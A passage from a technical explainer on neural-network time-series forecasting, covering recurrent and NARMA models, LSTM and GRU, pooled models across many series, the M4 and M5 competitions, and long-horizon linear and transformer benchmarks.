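Reconstructing the past shocks requires a starting guess. In the example above, suppose the starting forecast is 10 too high. The next three forecasts are then 4 too low, 1.6 too high, and 0.64 too low. The mistake fades because $\theta$ has an absolute value below 1, and statisticians call a process with this property invertible. With $\theta = 1.25$, the same mistake would grow to 12.5 and then 15.6, and more data would not correct it.

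For linear models, the forecaster can usually choose a version whose weights on past values fade. A moving-average model with $\theta = 2$ has the same autocorrelations as one with $\theta = 0.5$ and shocks twice as large, so the forecaster can use the second. The exception is a $\theta$ of exactly 1 or −1, where the weights never fade. Differencing a straight trend with independent noise produces a $\theta$ of −1.

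Nonlinear processes offer no such escape. Connor, Atlas and Martin (1991), in *Recurrent Networks and NARMA Modeling*, treated recurrent networks as nonlinear ARMA models, in which the forecast is an unknown function of past values and past errors:

$$\hat y_t = h(y_{t-1}, \dots, y_{t-p},\; e_{t-1}, \dots, e_{t-q})$$

A network can approximate h if it receives its own past errors, $y_{t-1} - \hat y_{t-1}$ and earlier ones, as inputs. That feedback makes it recurrent. They point out that a nonlinear model in terms of past shocks can't always be rewritten in terms of past values, as an invertible linear one can. Even the exact past shocks may not be enough if the next value also depends on the state of the process before those shocks.

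The earlier series $y_t = e_t + 0.5\,e_{t-1}e_{t-2}$ shows that invertibility can depend on the size of the shocks. Each step multiplies an error in the estimated past shocks by roughly half the size of a shock. If shocks are typically around 1, the error from a wrong starting guess usually dies out. If they are around 10, the error grows about fivefold at every step and soon dominates the forecast.

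Feedback from past errors also spreads the effect of a bad observation over several forecasts. In the ARMA(1,1) example, a recording mistake of +100 shifts the next four forecasts by 100, −40, 16 and −6.4, whereas in an AR(1) model it would affect only one. Connor, Martin and Atlas (1994), in *Recurrent neural networks and robust time series prediction*, found that nonlinear ARMA networks had advantages over feed-forward ones on series with a moving-average component, but that ordinary least-squares training made them sensitive to outliers. They therefore filtered outliers from both the inputs and the targets before estimating the weights. On electricity demand data, the filter automatically removed the dips caused by holidays, and networks trained on the filtered series forecast better.

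A forecaster can also keep the moving-average part outside the network by using the earlier method, which pairs a network with an ARMA model for the errors. In *Neural networks for nonlinear regression with serially correlated disturbances*, that method also improved on adding lagged variables in tests on real cloud-cover data from a range of locations.

### Why recurrence can learn from less data

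*Recurrent Neural Networks for Nonlinear Time Series* (2026) gives theoretical support for choosing recurrence over a long window. It derives upper bounds on forecast error for data from nonlinear ARMA processes with several series and outside inputs. It splits this error into approximation error, which arises because the network cannot represent the true process exactly, and estimation error, which arises because data are limited. Both shrink as the sample grows, provided the network grows with it at a suitable rate.

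The theory's main result is that, for an invertible process, the upper limit on a recurrent network's error falls faster with more data than the limit for methods that rely on long lists of lags. A flexible function of 50 lags is hard to learn because the data needed rise steeply with the number of inputs. If the process is invertible, a compact state can replace those lags, and the network only has to learn how to update the state and turn it into a forecast.

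A feed-forward network takes a fixed number of past values as input. For processes with infinitely many lags, *Theoretical analysis of deep neural networks for temporally dependent observations* (2022) trains the network on only the most recent d lags and shows, under two additional assumptions, that its forecasts still approach the best possible accuracy.

In the supplementary materials, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) restrict the recurrent weights so that each hidden unit loses at least a fixed fraction of its previous value at every step. They prove that the influence of old inputs on the state then fades geometrically. They also assume that dependence in the data fades exponentially. The result for recurrent networks therefore doesn't show that recurrence helps when the distant past matters. It also compares upper limits on error, so it doesn't guarantee that a recurrent network will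 be more accurate on a particular series of 100 or 1,000 values.

### Vanishing gradients and the LSTM

Training a recurrent network involves calculating how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The influence of an early value passes through every later update, and each update multiplies it by a recurrent weight and by the slope of g. The logistic curve's slope is never more than 0.25, so with a recurrent weight of 1, ten updates shrink the influence to less than one millionth of its original size. Training then barely adjusts the weights to make use of the early value, which is known as the vanishing gradient problem.

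Larger weights can instead make the gradient grow. A factor of 1.1 per step compounds to nearly 14,000 after 100 steps, and training becomes unstable. According to Desbouvries and colleagues, capping the size of the gradient is an efficient way to limit this. Capping does not help with vanishing gradients, so researchers changed the design of the network.

The LSTM, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, adds a second list of numbers, the cell state $C_t$. Three gates, each a list of values between 0 and 1, control what enters and leaves it:

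$$\begin{aligned}
f_t &= \sigma(W_f h_{t-1} + u_f\, y_t + b_f) \\
i_t &= \sigma(W_i h_{t-1} + u_i\, y_t + b_i) \\
o_t &= \sigma(W_o h_{t-1} + u_o\, y_t + b_o) \\
\tilde C_t &= \tanh(W_c h_{t-1} + u_c\, y_t + b_c) \\
C_t &= f_t \odot C_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde C_t \\
h_t &= o_t \odot \tanh(C_t)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The forget gate $f_t$ sets how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate $i_t$ sets how much of the new candidate $\tilde C_t$ to add, and the output gate $o_t$ sets how much of the result reaches the hidden state. The old cell state passes to the next step without going through an S-shaped curve. If the forget gate stays at 0.99, 37% of a stored number remains after 100 steps. If it drops to 0, perhaps because the series has jumped to a new level, the network discards the number at once.

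The GRU has two gates and no separate cell state. Its update is

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot \tilde h_t$$

where $\tilde h_t$ is a candidate state computed from the new value and part of the old state. This has the same form as simple exponential smoothing, with the fixed fraction $\alpha$ replaced by a gate $z_t$ that the network recomputes at every step.

Seasonality remains difficult for gated networks. A smooth yearly wave in monthly data takes two numbers to store, but an arbitrary monthly pattern takes up to eleven, and the network has to learn to store them separately and use the right one each month. Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019), in *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, concluded that recurrent networks can model seasonality directly if all the series in a dataset have similar seasonal patterns. Otherwise, they recommended removing the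 seasonality first.

The gates also multiply the number of parameters. With 8 units, an LSTM has 329 parameters, compared with 89 for the simple network. With 50 units, the LSTM has 10,451 and the simple network has 2,651.

### Early comparisons

Connor and colleagues tested their 1991 networks in a competition run by the Puget Sound Power and Light Company, a utility in Washington State. Entrants had to forecast the electricity load for each working day between November 1990 and March 1991 from the previous working day. The recurrent entry, which used separate networks for different days of the week, did poorly, and a linear model won. The researchers then built new networks, one for each hour of the day, with almost the same inputs as the winner. These forecast better than the linear model, but this is weaker evidence than a win in the competition because the researchers already knew which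 design had won.

Giving the recurrent networks the latest forecast error as an input improved their forecasts from average to superior, but the same input did not help the linear models. The researchers also trained a recurrent and a feed-forward network on identical inputs to forecast the 5 p.m. load. The recurrent network had a 6% lower squared error in the winter of 1990–91, but the feed-forward network did better in every earlier winter they tried. They attribute the difference to growth in demand, which had pushed loads in 1990–91 above anything in the training data.

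Gers, Eck and Schmidhuber (2001), in *Applying LSTM to Time Series Predictable through Time-Window Approaches*, tested the LSTM on two standard series where a short window was already known to work, the simulated chaotic Mackey–Glass series and the laser series from the Santa Fe competition. The LSTM had solved many tasks that fixed-window methods could not, but it did not outperform them on these series. They suggested using it only when simpler approaches fail. Schmidhuber co-invented the LSTM, which makes the advice more persuasive.

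### Simulated and real share returns

Berger (2025), in *Deep Learning and Econometric Time Series Analysis*, tested whether recurrent networks can learn an ARMA process from a realistic amount of financial data. He simulated 1,280 daily returns from an ARMA(1,1) model with $\phi = 0.8$, $\theta = 0.1$ and volatility clustering. He used the first 1,024 days for training and validation and the last 256 for testing.

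The simple recurrent network had the lowest test error (root mean squared error), at 0.253, against 0.307 for the LSTM and 0.310 for the GRU. It was also the only one of the three whose residuals passed a test for remaining autocorrelation. Adding layers improved the fit to the training data but made the forecasts worse. The LSTM with the lowest training error, 0.207, had four layers and a test error of 0.393.

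Berger repeated the simulation with other coefficients, and the simple network still had the lowest errors. But when the moving-average term was large ($\theta = 0.7$ with $\phi = 0.2$, and $\theta = 0.5$ with $\phi = 0.4$), its residuals also failed the autocorrelation test. A simple recurrent network can represent such a process, but with about a thousand observations, training did not find the right weights.

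For real data, he used daily returns on the S&P 500 share index, training on about four years and testing on the next.

| Test year | ARMA | Simple recurrent | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.099 | 1.097 | 1.088 | 1.094 |
| 2019 | 0.791 | 0.787 | 0.775 | 0.781 |
| 2020 | 2.171 | 2.038 | | |
| 2021 | 0.860 | | | |
| 2022 | 1.585 | 1.409 | 1.408 | 1.524 |

*Root mean squared error of one-day forecasts, in percentage points; lower is better. Blank cells mean that no version of the network beat ARMA on both training and test data.*

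Berger concludes that a simple recurrent network is a solid alternative to ARMA, but the table supports this less than it appears to. In 2018 and 2019, the best ARMA model had no lags and forecast a constant, and the networks improved on it by 0.2% to 2%. The largest gain, 11% in 2022, came against an ARMA model whose error exceeded the standard deviation of that year's returns (1.51), so a constant would have beaten it too. Berger also tried 9,120 configurations and chose the reported ones partly by their test error. With that many configurations and nearly unpredictable data, some would beat the benchmark by luck.

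### Long memory

A series has long memory if its autocorrelations fade much more slowly than geometrically. Balagula, Baimel and Aharon (2026), in *Comparing time series and neural network models of long memory*, found strong long memory in hourly electricity prices in six regions of the Russian grid. They compared an LSTM and another deep network with models that use fractional differencing in a simulated day-ahead market.

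In most cases the best model was a seasonal long-memory model with calendar information. It has one ordinary lag and a fractional difference at lag 24, the same hour on the previous day. Its forecasts were on average about 0.5% better than the deep network's, a gap small enough to call a tie on accuracy, but it used far fewer parameters.

A fractional difference suits this kind of dependence because a single parameter sets a long, slowly declining list of weights. With an order of 0.4, as in the earlier bond-index example, the weight on the same hour ten days earlier would still be 0.011. If the weights declined geometrically from the same first two values, 0.4 and 0.12, that weight would be 0.000008. Recurrent networks can approximate the slower decline by combining units with different decay rates, but they have to learn it from the data.

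### Short series and the cost of tuning

Short series limit recurrent networks as they do feed-forward ones, and Hewamalage and colleagues add that a long series may have changed so much that its early part no longer helps. Recurrent networks are also slow to train, because each state depends on the one before and the software has to work through a sequence step by step. Hewamalage and colleagues review a 2017 study of electricity load by Bianchi and colleagues, which found that the LSTM and GRU performed about equally well and that the simple network was comparable and faster to train.

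Recurrent networks take more of the forecaster's time to tune than classical methods do. The user has to choose the number of units and layers, the learning rate, a stopping rule and a way of preparing the data, whereas automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing need almost no decisions. Hewamalage and colleagues tested how well recurrent networks do without expert attention, using standard designs and (semi-)automatic tuning on several public datasets. They deliberately left out specialised designs such as the recurrent network that won the M4 competition. They found the networks competitive with automatic ARIMA and exponential smoothing in many situations but "no silver bullets", and behind both methods in robustness, efficiency and ease of use.

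## Training one model on many series

A shop's monthly sales history may have only 100 values, too few for the 113-parameter network described earlier, but a retailer has thousands of such histories. A pooled model estimates one set of weights from all of them. Neural networks began to beat classical methods in large tests around 2018, after forecasters started training them this way.

### One set of weights, one scale

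To pool the data, a forecaster cuts every series into windows and stacks them as rows in one table. With 12 lags, one series of 100 values gives 88 rows, and 1,000 such series give 88,000. The 113-parameter network then has about 780 rows per parameter instead of 0.78. Januschowski, Gasthaus and colleagues (2022), in *Criteria for Classifying Forecasting Methods*, point out that pooling concerns only how the forecaster estimates the parameters. A pooled model still forecasts each series only from that series' own past, whereas a multivariate model would also use yesterday's sales in shop B to forecast shop A.

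Series with values of different magnitudes need a common scale. Suppose one series is 10, 12, 11, 14, 13, 15 and another is exactly 100 times larger. For the same percentage error, squared errors on the larger series are 10,000 times bigger, so the smaller one would have little effect on training. Montero-Manso and Hyndman (2020), in *Principles and Algorithms for Forecasting Groups of Time Series*, divide each series by its MASE denominator, which here is the average absolute change from one step to the next. That is 1.8 for the small series and 180 for the large one, so after division both become 5.6, 6.7, 6.1, 7.8, 7.2, 8.3.

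Scaling also discards information. The share of time that cars occupy a motorway lane cannot exceed 1, so a value of 0.95 can rise only slightly, but after scaling it may look like a value of 0.5 from a quieter lane. When Montero-Manso and Hyndman tested a deep network on many datasets, scaling lowered MASE by 5% on average but raised the absolute error in original units by 2%. Giving the network each series' scale as an extra input kept the improvement in MASE and removed the increase in absolute error.

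### Why one function can replace thousands

Montero-Manso and Hyndman prove that a single function for a pool of series need not be a compromise, even when the series follow different processes, if the function takes the whole of each series as its input. Automatic ARIMA, for example, takes a series, picks a model, estimates it and returns a forecast. That whole procedure is one function from series to forecasts, because it always returns the same forecast for the same series. So one function can reproduce every forecast that a thousand separate ARIMA models would make.

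In ordinary regression, a single function may not be able to fit every series. If a forecaster predicts ice-cream sales and umbrella sales from temperature alone, the same temperature requires two different forecasts, which no single function of temperature can give.

The proof shows only that such a function exists, and training may not find it. The result also fails for short windows. For example, if two AR(1) series with mean zero and equal variance have weights of 0.9 and 0.1, and both now stand at 10, the right forecasts are 9 and 1. A pooled linear model with one lag learns a weight of about 0.5 and forecasts about 5 for both. A longer window shows how quickly each series tends to return to its mean, which lets a flexible model tell them apart. Pooled models therefore need longer windows than the single-series models they replace.

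Montero-Manso and Hyndman also compare how much each approach can overfit, using a standard bound from learning theory. With K independent series, each worth N independent observations, and errors on a scale from 0 to 1, the following holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$E_{\text{out}} < E_{\text{in}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2NK}}$$

Here $E_{\text{in}}$ is the average training error, $E_{\text{out}}$ is the expected error on new data, and $C$ is the number of candidate functions the method chooses from. If a forecaster picks separately from $c$ candidates for each of the $K$ series, there are $c^K$ possible combinations, so $\ln C$ becomes $K \ln c$. The $K$ then largely cancels, so adding more series does not tighten the bound.

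Suppose there are 1,000 series of 50 observations each, and each model is chosen from 1,000 candidates. At 95% confidence, the square-root term is 0.26 for separate models and 0.01 for a pooled one. The pooled model could be chosen from $1{,}000^{1{,}000}$ candidates before its term reached 0.26, so it can be far more complex than any of the separate models and still have the same guarantee.

Montero-Manso and Hyndman describe choosing the method with the better error bound as a heuristic, because a method with a looser bound can still forecast better. The bound assumes that the series are independent, and series from a thousand shops in the same recession are not. For one particular series, a separate model of the same type has the better worst-case guarantee, because it can fit that series without regard to the others.

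### Pooled linear autoregressions

A pooled network differs from ARIMA in both pooling and nonlinearity. To separate the effects of the two, Montero-Manso and Hyndman pooled a linear AR model. They stacked the windows from all the series in a dataset and fitted one linear regression by least squares, without seasonal adjustment or stationarity tests.

On the 617 monthly series of the first M competition, the pooled AR model beat automatic ARIMA, exponential smoothing and Theta once it had about 25 lags, while automatic ARIMA needed about 1,600 parameters for the same series. Going from 12 to 13 lags cut the pooled model's error by almost 30%. With 13 lags, the model can compare last month with the same month a year earlier, as the regression on the airline data did.

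A pooled linear model also beat the single-series methods on nearly all the other datasets, including M4, cash-machine withdrawals, electricity and road traffic. But Montero-Manso and Hyndman compared test errors across all window lengths, and a forecaster who had to choose the length in advance might do somewhat worse. On the full set of monthly M3 series, where the shortest series limited the window length, a network with five layers of 32 units came close to the classical methods, but the linear model did not.

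They then treated all 100,000 M4 series, from hourly to yearly, as one dataset, with only 12 lags.

| Method | MASE |
|---|---|
| Automatic ARIMA, one model per series | 0.762 |
| Exponential smoothing, one model per series | 0.764 |
| Theta, one model per series | 0.775 |
| Linear, one model for all series | 0.928 |
| Linear, one model per frequency | 0.856 |
| Network, one model for all series | 0.815 |
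| Network, one model per frequency | 0.763 |
| Network, one model for all series, with series features as extra inputs | 0.760 |

*One-step forecasts; lower is better.*

With the same 12 lags and data, the network's error was 12% lower than the linear model's, so nonlinearity helps when one model has to cover very different series. Extra inputs describing each series, such as its frequency, improved the network further, but the best pooled model only matched ARIMA.

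More flexible models did better on separate parts of M4. For the 23,000 yearly series, a pooled model with 24 weights, for 12 lags and their squares, had a MASE of 3.01, which would have placed second in the competition on that measure.

Two further experiments suggest why pooling works. The classical single-series models had lower training errors than the pooled models but lost more accuracy on new data, so their main weakness was overfitting. Montero-Manso and Hyndman also split the monthly M4 series into ten groups at random and fitted a linear model to each group. Together, the ten models forecast better than one linear model fitted to all the series. The series in a random group are no more alike than those in the full set, so the gain must come from having ten times as many weights.

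The weights of a pooled AR model are easy to read, but they describe the whole collection of series. A forecaster cannot use them to work out the autocorrelations of one shop's sales or how long a shock to those sales will last.

### M4 and the hybrid that won it

The M4 competition of 2018 was the first large public test won by a method that used a neural network. According to *The M4 Competition*, the winner's average sMAPE was close to 10% lower than that of the organisers' combination benchmark, an average of three exponential smoothing methods. The runner-up used a learning algorithm to weight a combination of seven classical methods and one machine-learning method. The winner and runner-up both learned from many series at once. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the combination benchmark, and only one beat Naive 2.

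Slawek Smyl, a data scientist at Uber, built the winning method, ES-RNN, which combines exponential smoothing with a recurrent network. Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) explain in a company article, *M4 Forecasting Competition*, that networks trained across many series tend to "average their responses too much". The M4 data also came from many sources and had no dates, so a network could not tell which month a value belonged to. ES-RNN therefore gives each series a few parameters of its own.

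Smyl (2020), in *A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks*, describes the steps. For a monthly series, two smoothing equations track a level $l_t$ and a seasonal factor $s_t$ for each month:

$$l_t = \alpha\,\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\,\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

Suppose the level is 200, this month's seasonal factor is 1.2, $\alpha$ is 0.3, $\beta$ is 0.1, and this month's sales are 252. Dividing sales by the seasonal factor gives 252 / 1.2 = 210, so the new level is 0.3 × 210 + 0.7 × 200 = 203. The seasonal factor for the same month next year becomes 1.204.

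The method then divides each value in the input window by the latest level and by that value's seasonal factor, and takes the logarithm. The 252 becomes ln(252 / (203 × 1.2)) = 0.034. Every series, whatever its size, now has inputs close to zero. An LSTM network shared by all the series reads these inputs, together with a label for the type of data, such as finance or demographics, and returns one number for each future month. The forecast for h months ahead reverses the scaling:

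$$\hat y_{t+h} = l_t \times s_{t+h} \times \exp(\text{network output}_h)$$

If next month's factor is 0.9 and the network returns 0.02, the forecast is 203 × 0.9 × 1.020 = 186.4. The smoothing equations have no trend term, so the network supplies the trend, which need not be a straight line.

Training adjusts each series' own parameters, which for a monthly series are $\alpha$, $\beta$ and 12 starting seasonal factors, together with the network weights that all series share. After each pass through the data, the software recalculates every level and seasonal factor with the new parameter values. The usual alternative is to remove seasonality before training, but Smyl notes that such adjustments are likely to be least accurate at the end of a series, where they matter most for the forecast. His method instead chooses the adjustment to make the final forecasts more accurate.

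Smyl added a penalty that keeps the level smooth, because a jagged level led the network to fit spurious seasonal patterns. He thinks the method might not have won without it. His early versions forecast too high, probably because of the logarithms, so he trained most of the networks on pinball loss at quantiles slightly below 0.5. The final forecasts were averages over several training runs and over the last few passes through the data in each run.

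ES-RNN was weaker on daily and weekly series. Smyl later found that the smoothing coefficients for these series had not converged by the end of training. Tripling their learning rate made the results comparable to the best benchmarks.

The M4 result does not show how much of the gain came from pooling, because ES-RNN also differed from the classical methods in its nonlinear trend, smoothness penalty and heavy averaging. It still kept a readable level and seasonal pattern for each series, which a fully pooled network does not provide.

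### DeepAR and N-BEATS

DeepAR, a recurrent network developed at Amazon by Salinas, Flunkert and Gasthaus (2017), is trained on many related series, such as the sales of thousands of products. At each step it outputs the parameters of a probability distribution for the next value, for example its mean and spread, and training makes the observed values as likely as possible under those distributions. To forecast further ahead, it draws a random value from the distribution, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats. Salinas and his co-authors report accuracy gains of around 15% over the best existing methods on several real datasets, though the comparison is their own.

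N-BEATS uses only feed-forward layers, arranged in blocks. Each block produces a partial forecast and an estimate of its own input. The next block receives the difference between that input and the estimate, and the final forecast is the sum of all the partial forecasts. In one version, the first group of blocks can produce only smooth trends and the second only seasonal waves, so a user can see how much each contributes. For the first step of an hourly series in *N-BEATS* (2019), the trend is 0.9726 and the seasonal part is −0.0003, which gives a forecast of 0.9723 against an outcome of 0.9687. The two parts describe the forecast but do not directly measure correlation in the series.

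### M5

The M5 competition of 2020 used data much better suited to pooling. *The M5 Accuracy competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2020) describes 42,840 series of daily sales at Walmart. The series cover 3,049 products in ten stores, plus totals by product, department, store and state. Entrants had to forecast the next 28 days from more than five years of sales history, plus data on prices, holidays and the days when customers could pay with food benefits.

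The score divided squared errors by those of a naive forecast on the training data, gave more weight to series with higher dollar sales, and counted all 12 aggregation levels equally. The organisers chose squared errors because many products sell nothing on most days, whereas absolute errors would have rewarded forecasts close to zero.

Four of the top five entries relied mainly on boosted trees. A decision tree sorts examples by yes-or-no questions about the inputs, such as whether last week's sales were above 3, and predicts one number for each resulting group. Boosting adds trees one at a time, each trained to correct the errors of those before it. The winner, the undergraduate YeonJun Im, trained 220 boosted-tree models, each on data from one store, or from one category or department within a store, and averaged the forecasts of six of them for each series. Each model was therefore trained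 on many series but not on the whole dataset. Half of the models forecast recursively.

The runner-up, Matthias Anderer, adjusted his boosted trees to match N-BEATS forecasts for the five most aggregated levels. Third place went to an average of 43 LSTM networks based on DeepAR.

| Level (number of series) | Exponential smoothing | First: trees | Second: trees and N-BEATS | Third: LSTMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
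| All sales (1) | 0.43 | 0.199 | 0.186 | 0.236 |
| Store (10) | 0.58 | 0.400 | 0.416 | 0.421 |
| Store and department (70) | 0.73 | 0.573 | 0.594 | 0.600 |
| Product (3,049) | 1.01 | 0.966 | 1.023 | 0.950 |
| Product in one store (30,490) | 0.91 | 0.884 | 0.907 | 0.875 |
| Average of all 12 levels | 0.67 | 0.520 | 0.528 | 0.536 |

*Weighted scaled error; lower is better. The exponential smoothing figures follow from published percentage gaps.*

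The winner beat exponential smoothing, the best benchmark, by 22.4% overall. The gap was 53% for total sales but only about 3% for individual products in individual stores, where sales are mostly random, which limits how accurate any method can be. The LSTM entry was the most accurate of the top 50 teams at forecasting each product's combined sales across all stores, while the overall runner-up was slightly less accurate than exponential smoothing at that level.

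A typical user would gain less than 22.4%, which was the best result among 5,507 teams. Only 415 of them beat exponential smoothing. The benchmark also had no data on prices or holidays. When Makridakis and colleagues gave a similar exponential smoothing method information on promotions and special events, its error fell by about 6%, and the same kind of information improved ARIMA by 13%. Part of the winners' lead therefore came from extra data. Essentially all of the top 50 teams pooled across series, but the competition did not measure the effect of pooling on its own.

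Researchers at Amazon, where DeepAR was already in use, were surprised that trees did so well. *Forecasting with trees* (Januschowski, Wang and colleagues, 2021) argues that much of the reason was practical. The standard tree software works well with its default settings, handles missing values, trains quickly and is unaffected by the scale of its inputs. It also had a loss function suited to data with many zeros, and the deep-learning toolkits did not.

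With default settings, DeepAR's forecasts of the M5 product-store series had an average quantile loss of 0.440, against 0.336 for the winner of M5's companion competition on uncertainty. Replacing the default distribution with one designed for counts reduced DeepAR's loss to 0.347. The choice of distribution accounted for most of the gap, so M5 is weak evidence that trees inherently forecast retail sales better than networks.

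### Network ensembles against classical ensembles

The most direct follow-up to the 2018 comparison came from some of the same researchers. In *Statistical, Machine Learning and Deep Learning forecasting methods*, Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues (2022) reused the 1,045 monthly M3 series, but this time trained the networks on all the series together. They used four designs from an Amazon toolkit: DeepAR, a feed-forward network, a transformer and WaveNet, a network originally built to generate audio. They trained 50 copies of each design and took the median forecast for each design and across all 200 networks. The classical benchmark was the median of automatic ARIMA and automatic exponential smoothing.

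| Method | sMAPE, months 1–6 | sMAPE, months 13–18 | sMAPE, all 18 months | MASE | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential smoothing | 9.09% | 13.72% | 11.17% | 0.90 | 34 |
| ARIMA and exponential smoothing | 8.93% | 13.66% | 10.97% | 0.88 | 78 |
| Feed-forward, one per series | 9.53% | 15.00% | 12.29% | 0.96 | 83 |
| Feed-forward, pooled | 10.09% | 13.69% | 11.51% | 0.91 | 1,370 |
| DeepAR, pooled | 9.23% | 13.60% | 11.25% | 0.93 | 9,064 |
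| All 200 pooled networks | 8.83% | 12.50% | 10.41% | 0.86 | 20,680 |

*Lower is better. Minutes cover training and forecasting but not the search for good settings.*

Pooling coincided with a 6% drop in the feed-forward network's sMAPE, though the network's tuning and its method of forecasting several steps at once had also changed. No pooled design alone beat exponential smoothing on sMAPE. Together, the 200 networks beat the classical pair by 5.1% on sMAPE and 2.3% on MASE. Their forecasts were 8.1% worse than the pair's for the first month and 8.4% better for the eighteenth.

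Makridakis and his co-authors attribute this pattern to the training target. ARIMA and exponential smoothing minimise one-step errors, while the networks learned to forecast all 18 months. To check this, they fitted the same exponential smoothing method both ways. The version fitted to 18-step errors was worse at short horizons and better at long ones. Some of the networks' advantage at long horizons may therefore come from the fitting criterion, in which case classical methods could share it.

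On all 3,003 M3 series, the network ensemble had an sMAPE of 12.27%, against 13.04% for the classical pair, a gain of 5.9%. A second test with an earlier forecast date gave a similar result. But the classical pair was a fairly weak benchmark. Theta alone scored 13.05% on the full set, and the best classical method in the same comparison scored 12.71%, which cuts the networks' lead to 3.5%. On the 1,045 monthly series, Theta scored 10.89% in the 2018 comparison, slightly better than the pair.

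The classical ensemble also had two methods, while the network ensemble had four. To compare ensembles of equal size, Makridakis and colleagues tried every pair of network designs on the full set, and each pair beat the classical ensemble, by 0.4% to 6.1%. They did not test a larger classical ensemble, but they note that the median of four simple classical methods came sixth in M4, close behind the runner-up, so a four-method ensemble would have been a stronger benchmark.

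The network ensemble took about 14 days of computing on the 1,045 series, against 78 minutes for the classical pair. The search for good settings took another 7,289 hours, or about ten months. About 75 networks would have been nearly as accurate as 200, in roughly a third of the computing time. Reusing a trained model also reduces the computing time per forecast. In an example from Januschowski and colleagues for a large retail dataset, DeepAR trained in about an hour and then took 100 milliseconds per series on a laptop, while exponential smoothing took 30 milliseconds. At those speeds, 30,000 series would take DeepAR under two hours, including training, and exponential smoothing 15 minutes.

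A pooled linear regression came last in the M3 comparison, with an sMAPE of 16.99%, worse than Naive 2. This conflicts with Montero-Manso and Hyndman's results. The regression's window was short, at 18 months for monthly series and eight quarters for quarterly ones, but that probably doesn't fully explain the error. Eight quarterly lags are enough to reproduce the seasonal naive forecast, yet the regression's error on quarterly data was 17.52%, against 9.95% for Naive 2. An error that large suggests a problem with the data scaling or model fitting, so the result is poor evidence against pooled linear models in general.

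### "Statistical" and "machine learning" as labels

The organisers of the M competitions sorted methods into statistical and machine-learning ones and drew conclusions about each group. Januschowski and colleagues, in a response to M4 that first appeared in 2020, think this division is a mistake. They say that in practice "statistical" has meant variants of exponential smoothing and ARIMA, and "machine learning" has meant everything else, or just networks and trees. They object in particular to the claim from the 2018 comparison that "the accuracy of ML models is below that of statistical ones".

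They show that the usual ways of telling statistical methods from machine-learning methods do not work. Exponential smoothing with a damped trend is nonlinear, and some machine-learning methods are linear. Machine-learning methods can estimate uncertainty in addition to producing point forecasts. Accuracy on new data, often seen as the mark of machine learning, has long been a standard focus in forecasting. They propose instead describing each method by properties such as whether it is pooled or fitted to single series, whether it forecasts a distribution or a single number, how much computing it needs, and whether it is linear.

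Their group included the developers of DeepAR, so they had an interest in defending networks. But the evidence from other researchers mostly supports them. For example, the networks that did poorly in the 2018 comparison were all fitted to single series. ES-RNN is both a statistical model and a neural network. A pooled AR model is purely statistical, yet it owes its accuracy to the large combined training set that pooled networks also rely on.

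A method's accuracy depends on the length of the window, the variety of the series and the flexibility of the model, as well as on whether it is pooled. On the mixed M4 data, a pooled linear model with 12 lags did much worse than separate ARIMA models, while a pooled network with the same lags did only somewhat worse.

The old labels still describe a difference in how people work. Makridakis and his co-authors point out that a classical forecaster starts by choosing a structure for each series, whereas the leading M5 teams relied on repeated experiments and cross-validation and needed little knowledge of forecasting. The winner, they say, had little experience of forecasting sales.

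## Forecasting many steps ahead from a long history

Forecasts in the M4 competition covered at most 48 steps. A grid operator with years of readings may want to forecast the hourly load for the next month, which is 720 steps. Since about 2021, machine-learning researchers have treated this kind of forecasting as a separate task, using networks that take in hundreds of past values and return hundreds of future ones in a single pass.

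### The standard benchmarks

Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto (2026), in *Are We Winning the Wrong Game?*, trace the usual test to the paper behind Informer, a 2021 transformer. It scored models at a fixed set of horizons by mean squared error and mean absolute error, averaged over all test windows. Later papers settled on horizons of 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps, and most use some or all of these datasets:

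| Dataset | Contents | Series | Interval | Values per series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1, ETTh2 | Load and oil readings from electrical transformers | 7 each | 1 hour | 17,420 |
| ETTm1, ETTm2 | The same kind of readings | 7 each | 15 minutes | 69,680 |
| Electricity | Customers' consumption | 321 | 1 hour | 26,304 |
| Traffic | Occupancy of San Francisco freeways | 862 | 1 hour | 17,544 |
| Weather | Readings in Germany | 21 | 10 minutes | 52,696 |
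| Exchange | Exchange rates | 8 | 1 day | 7,588 |
| ILI | US flu-like illness | 7 | 1 week | 966 |

The ILI series are short, so researchers forecast them only 24 to 60 weeks ahead. They compute errors after standardizing each series with its training mean and standard deviation. Always predicting the mean would therefore give a mean squared error of roughly 1.

### One linear layer is 96 autoregressions

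The simplest network for this task is a single linear layer, with no hidden units and no nonlinearity. With 336 inputs and 96 outputs it computes

$$\hat y_{t+h} = \sum_{i=1}^{336} w_{h,i}\; y_{t+1-i}, \qquad h = 1, \dots, 96$$

Each value of h has its own 336 weights, so the layer has 336 × 96 = 32,256 weights. For each h, the formula is a direct autoregression on 336 lags. On hourly data, the layer uses two weeks of history to forecast the next four days.

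Some familiar forecasting rules are special cases of this layer. If $w_{h,1} = 1$ for every h and the other weights are zero, the layer repeats the last value. Seasonal naive with a daily cycle also sets 96 weights to 1 and the rest to zero. One of the 96 is $w_{1,24}$, which copies the value from the same hour yesterday into the first forecast. A recursive AR(336) model also produces a table of 32,256 weights, but it generates them from only 336 coefficients.

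The layer can have so many weights because it uses the same ones for every series in the dataset, like the pooled AR models in the previous section. With 70% of the Electricity data used for training, each of the 321 customers provides 17,981 windows, so each regression has about 5.8 million rows for its 336 weights, though the rows overlap heavily.

### Linear models against transformers

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, used this layer to challenge the transformers of the time. A transformer scores how well each time step in the window matches every other step, then uses the scores as weights to average information across steps. These weights change with the window, whereas a linear layer's weights stay fixed after training. The scores don't depend on the order of the steps, so the network needs each step's position as an additional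 input.

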